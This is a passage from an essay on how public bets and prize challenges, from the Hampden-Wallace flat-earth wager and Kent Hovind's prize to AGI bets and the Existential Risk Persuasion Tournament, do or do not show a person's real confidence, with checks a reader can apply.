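Hampden then refused for fifteen years to accept that he had lost. Shea's 1871 letter to the *Daily Telegraph*, *The Scientific Wager*, quotes him claiming the whole £1,000 with interest. Hampden wrote to Wallace's friends, his learned societies and his wife, calling Wallace a thief. The Chelmsford Chronicle's *The Libel Case* reports that at his 1875 trial Hampden, who conducted his own defence, insisted that he had "never wagered a shilling on the shape of the earth" and attacked the umpire he had accepted. The judge sent him to prison for 12 months. A year later he sued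 for his deposit and won, because English law treated wagers as void and let a loser reclaim his stake if he asked before the stakeholder paid it out. The affair cost Wallace considerably more than the £500 he had won, and Scientific American's *Wallace's Woeful Wager* quotes him calling it the most regrettable incident in his life. In 1885 Hampden was still describing himself as unbeaten and offering £100 for proof that the Earth curved.

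His stake was a costly signal when he put it down, and he was clearly sincere. But anyone who knew him only from his leaflets would have thought the scientists couldn't meet his challenge.

Climate bets have had similar problems. In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists $10,000 that the years 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. They were, but the Russians didn't pay. Annan had earlier tried to bet with Richard Lindzen, an American atmospheric physicist who doubted that warming would be serious. According to Annan, Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1. At those odds, the bet would have been worthwhile to Lindzen if he thought cooling had only a 2% chance. Lindzen disputed Annan's account. In 2007 the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a $10,000 bet on the next decade's temperatures. Gore declined, saying he didn't make such bets,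 but Armstrong kept a public score as though Gore had accepted.

The creationist preacher Kent Hovind offered $250,000 for "any empirical evidence" for evolution. A footnote in the terms widened "evolution" to include the origin of time, space, matter, stars and life, all without God. Another section required the applicant to prove beyond reasonable doubt that evolution was the only possible way these things could have come about. An attorney who reviewed the terms for the Talk.Origins Archive in 2002 concluded that the applicant would have to prove that God doesn't exist, since an all-powerful God could have made these things some other way.

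Hovind wouldn't name the judges or the wealthy friend who, he said, had the money in the bank. In a bankruptcy case six years earlier, he had declared that he had no income or property, and the bankruptcy judge had found that he had given false information. Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CA341* adds that he reserved the right to throw out evidence before the judges saw it.

The prize still persuaded people. Boing Boing (2005) printed a letter from a reader who cited it as an argument against evolution and said that the country's top scientists had debated Hovind and lost. The blog offered its own prize, which grew to $1 million, for empirical evidence that Jesus is not the son of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The blogger Jason Kottke made a similar pledge of $250,000 in *Inspired by Kent Hovind's $250,000 prize for evidence*. Nobody could win Hovind's prize, so offering it would have cost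 him nothing whatever he privately believed, and the size of the sum was not evidence of his confidence.

The magician James Randi also offered a prize, for a demonstration of paranormal powers, but claimants helped design their own tests and agreed to the conditions in writing. The prize was $1,000 in 1964 and $1 million from 1996, when an outside investment firm held and certified the money. In 1979 four Italian dowsers tried to trace whichever of three buried pipes had water running through it, while a lawyer held Randi's cheque. All four failed, though each had said beforehand that they were at least 99% sure of success.

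To pass a test by Randi's foundation in 2014, a man who said he could project a force from his hand needed at least eight of nine volunteers to identify him over a stand-in. Someone with no powers would pass about 2% of the time (10 chances in 512), so the foundation accepted a small risk of losing by chance. About a thousand people applied before the challenge ended in 2015, and none succeeded. One critic quoted Randi as saying "I always have an out". Randi replied that the critic had cut the end of the sentence, "I'm right!", from the quotation.

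### Challenges that nobody takes up

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. To win, Musk would need AI to pass three of five tests: follow a film, answer probing questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. All but the cooking test reappeared in the bet that Marcus later made with Brundage.

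Musk never replied. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his claims were off-the-cuff hunches. They also called the money "chump change" to him, which undermines their argument. If Musk was worth $200 billion, $500,000 was to him what 25 cents is to someone with $100,000. Whatever he believed, he had little to gain by accepting, and doing so would have given a critic a good deal of attention.

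Suppose Musk would have replied 5% of the time if he believed his forecast and 2% if he didn't. His silence then lowers the odds that he was sincere by about 3%, because silence had a probability of 95% in the first case and 98% in the second. Silence from Caplan, who has publicly sworn to bet or retract, would be much stronger evidence of insincerity. If he would accept 90% of the time when sincere and 30% when not, he would be seven times as likely to refuse if insincere. The psychic Sylvia Browne is a stronger case still. She accepted Randi's challenge twice on live television in 2001 and never took the test, though she claimed to have the powers to win it.

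An offer that nobody accepts is also weak evidence about the person who makes it. A pundit who publicly scoffs at AGI by 2029 but privately thinks it 60% likely would lose $20,000 on average by betting $100,000 against it at even odds. If there is only a 1% chance that a billionaire will accept the bet, the pundit's average loss falls to $200, and he gets the publicity either way. Marcus has argued against AI hype for years, so there is no reason to think he privately believed otherwise, but his unaccepted offer adds almost nothing to that evidence. His later bet with Brundage also adds little, because at those odds he needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even.

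The offer to Musk was much fairer than Hovind's, because Musk could have negotiated the tests, and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thought that passing them would be real progress. Its weakness was that it was addressed only to Musk. Barnett and Besiroglu took a greater risk by making their offer to a whole forum, where anyone who noticed that the tests were too easy could accept the bet, and two people did.

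### Terms, stakes and opponents

Writing the terms of your own bet isn't suspicious by itself, since somebody has to write them. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote theirs and lost. Yudkowsky wrote the terms of his 2017 bet with Caplan and gave Caplan the benefit of nearly every doubt. Hovind's terms were fake because no result could have made him pay. Readers can check for this by trying to describe a result that would make the person who wrote the terms lose. One sentence is enough to do that for the Marcus offer, while winning Hovind's prize would have required proving that God doesn't exist.

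Small stakes let people call themselves bettors while risking little money. The stake can also be smaller than it looks, as when Marcus and Brundage each promised to donate their money whoever won.

A bet between allies is a less obvious way to look credible. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about how suddenly AI would improve, but both worked on preventing AI from going disastrously wrong. Whoever won their Olympiad bet, someone worried about AI could claim to have been right. The bet was an honest attempt to settle an argument within one camp, but it would be misleading for an outsider to cite the result as a win for people who fear AI, because nobody from the other side took part. Allies can also privately forgive a debt or agree on a generous reading of the terms.

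### Winning by a month

Caplan's bet on the European Union shows how a bettor can win on the wording. In 2008 he bet $100 each with several people that no large member country would leave before 2020. When Britain voted to leave in June 2016, Caplan (2016) wrote that he expected to lose to the conservative commentator Mark Steyn, but that the terms hadn't been met yet. He said he would pay as soon as Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU officially removed Britain. One reader accused him of trying to "chisel". The economist David Henderson, who had bet $100 against him, agreed that Caplan hadn't lost yet.

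Britain was still formally an EU member on 1 January 2020, with its departure due on the 31st, so Caplan collected on the bet. In a concession that Caplan quoted in a later post, Steyn said he had taken the bet to be about what voters wanted, while Caplan had already thought ahead to the obstacles that would follow a vote. Caplan says he did foresee them.

Caplan won his bet that no large country would leave the EU before 2020, but Britain left a month after the deadline. He was entitled to the money, and he wasn't faking, since he had said publicly that he expected to lose. Still, the bet counts as much as any other in his record of 24 straight wins. A reader asked whether he would have accepted the same bet with a 2021 deadline. If so, he came within a month of losing, and if not, the bet was about how slowly governments move. Either way, the win is poor evidence that he understood how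 much the British wanted to leave. Barnett, by contrast, conceded his AI bet early because he thought a win at that point would be on a technicality.

Leaving out losses is more misleading than counting doubtful wins. If 100 people each make five forecasts by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right, and a movement that quotes only those three will look good at forecasting. Hampden left out his own loss by calling his only serious opponent a swindler and not counting him. Yudkowsky, by contrast, volunteered his 2016 losses on AlphaGo and Trump while discussing a new bet, where they could only make him look worse.

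### Borrowing a tournament's authority

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced such a wide range of forecasts that people can support almost any position by quoting one accurately. The superforecasters' median for AI causing extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, while the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20%. A sceptic can cite the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 as the view of the world's best forecasters, without adding that the same group gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Writers worried about AI can cite the experts' 3% instead and emphasise their knowledge of the subject, leaving out that many of them came from a movement already concerned about AI.

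Scott Alexander, who is worried about AI risk, reported both medians in Astral Codex Ten and said they embarrassed him. He praised the participants' skill and incentives, and said the result left him without his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts. Yet he lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only from 33% to 20–25%. His main reason was McCluskey's account of bad arguments made by some superforecasters. This is weak support, because McCluskey was on the worried side and saw only a small part of the tournament. But Alexander's readers can see how far his estimate is from the tournament's and what he relies on to justify the difference.

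Metaculus users had raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Alexander guesses that the XPT's superforecasters might have raised theirs by the same factor, from about 2% to 5%. Anyone who repeated the 5% without this explanation would be giving his guess the tournament's credibility, though the superforecasters never made that forecast.

Writers on both sides also use the word "superforecaster" for subjects where nobody has tested the skill. The sceptical reader who thought an argument must be weak if it didn't persuade people with excellent records was relying on records from questions about elections and wars due within two years. People who cite the 25% from Samotsvety, another team with an excellent record, are doing the same. The records are some evidence that these people reason carefully and know what a probability means, but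 they can't settle the matter, because forecasters with excellent records gave both 0.38% and 25%.

Taking part in a tournament is even weaker evidence of forecasting skill. About half of the experts dropped out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and the typical participant's forecasts did no better than extending the existing trend. A biography that mentions the XPT without a score shows only that the person signed up.

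### Checks for a reader

A bet is weaker evidence of confidence when the publicity is worth a large share of the stake. One of Caplan's readers recalls that Steyn offered to raise their EU bet from $100 to $1,000, which Caplan passed up. If the publicity was worth $50 to Caplan, taking the $100 bet at even odds shows only that he thought he had at least a 25% chance of winning. Taking the $1,000 bet would have been much stronger evidence of his confidence, because the minimum would have been 47.5%. Colbourn's bet needs the same care, since he said he made it mainly to show how serious he was.

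One check on a bet is whether it has an independent judge. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky on world output does not, because Caplan is both a party and the judge. The terms favour Karnofsky in doubtful cases, and Caplan marked GPT-4's exam fairly against his own interest, but if he declares himself the narrow winner in 2045, a reader should still want a second opinion.

In 2023 Alexander listed early signs that the superforecasters had underestimated AI. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but according to a leak, GPT-4's cost $63 million. They expected a machine to pass a version of the Turing test in 2060, while the experts expected 2045, and GPT-4 already seemed close. He concluded that the experts looked better. Later results on AI support his conclusion, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions scored by 2025. The complete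 record therefore supports trusting the experts more on AI progress, but gives no reason to think they are better forecasters in general.

An opponent who wants to win will look for ways the terms could cheat him, and the contract will reflect his objections. In the 2026 bet on explosive growth, Moll's rule about recoveries protects the sceptics, and MacAskill's rule that only humans count as people protects the believers. Hovind seems to have set his terms alone. A hostile opponent doesn't guarantee payment, though. Wallace and Hampden had an umpire and a stakeholder from the start, and Hampden still got out of paying.
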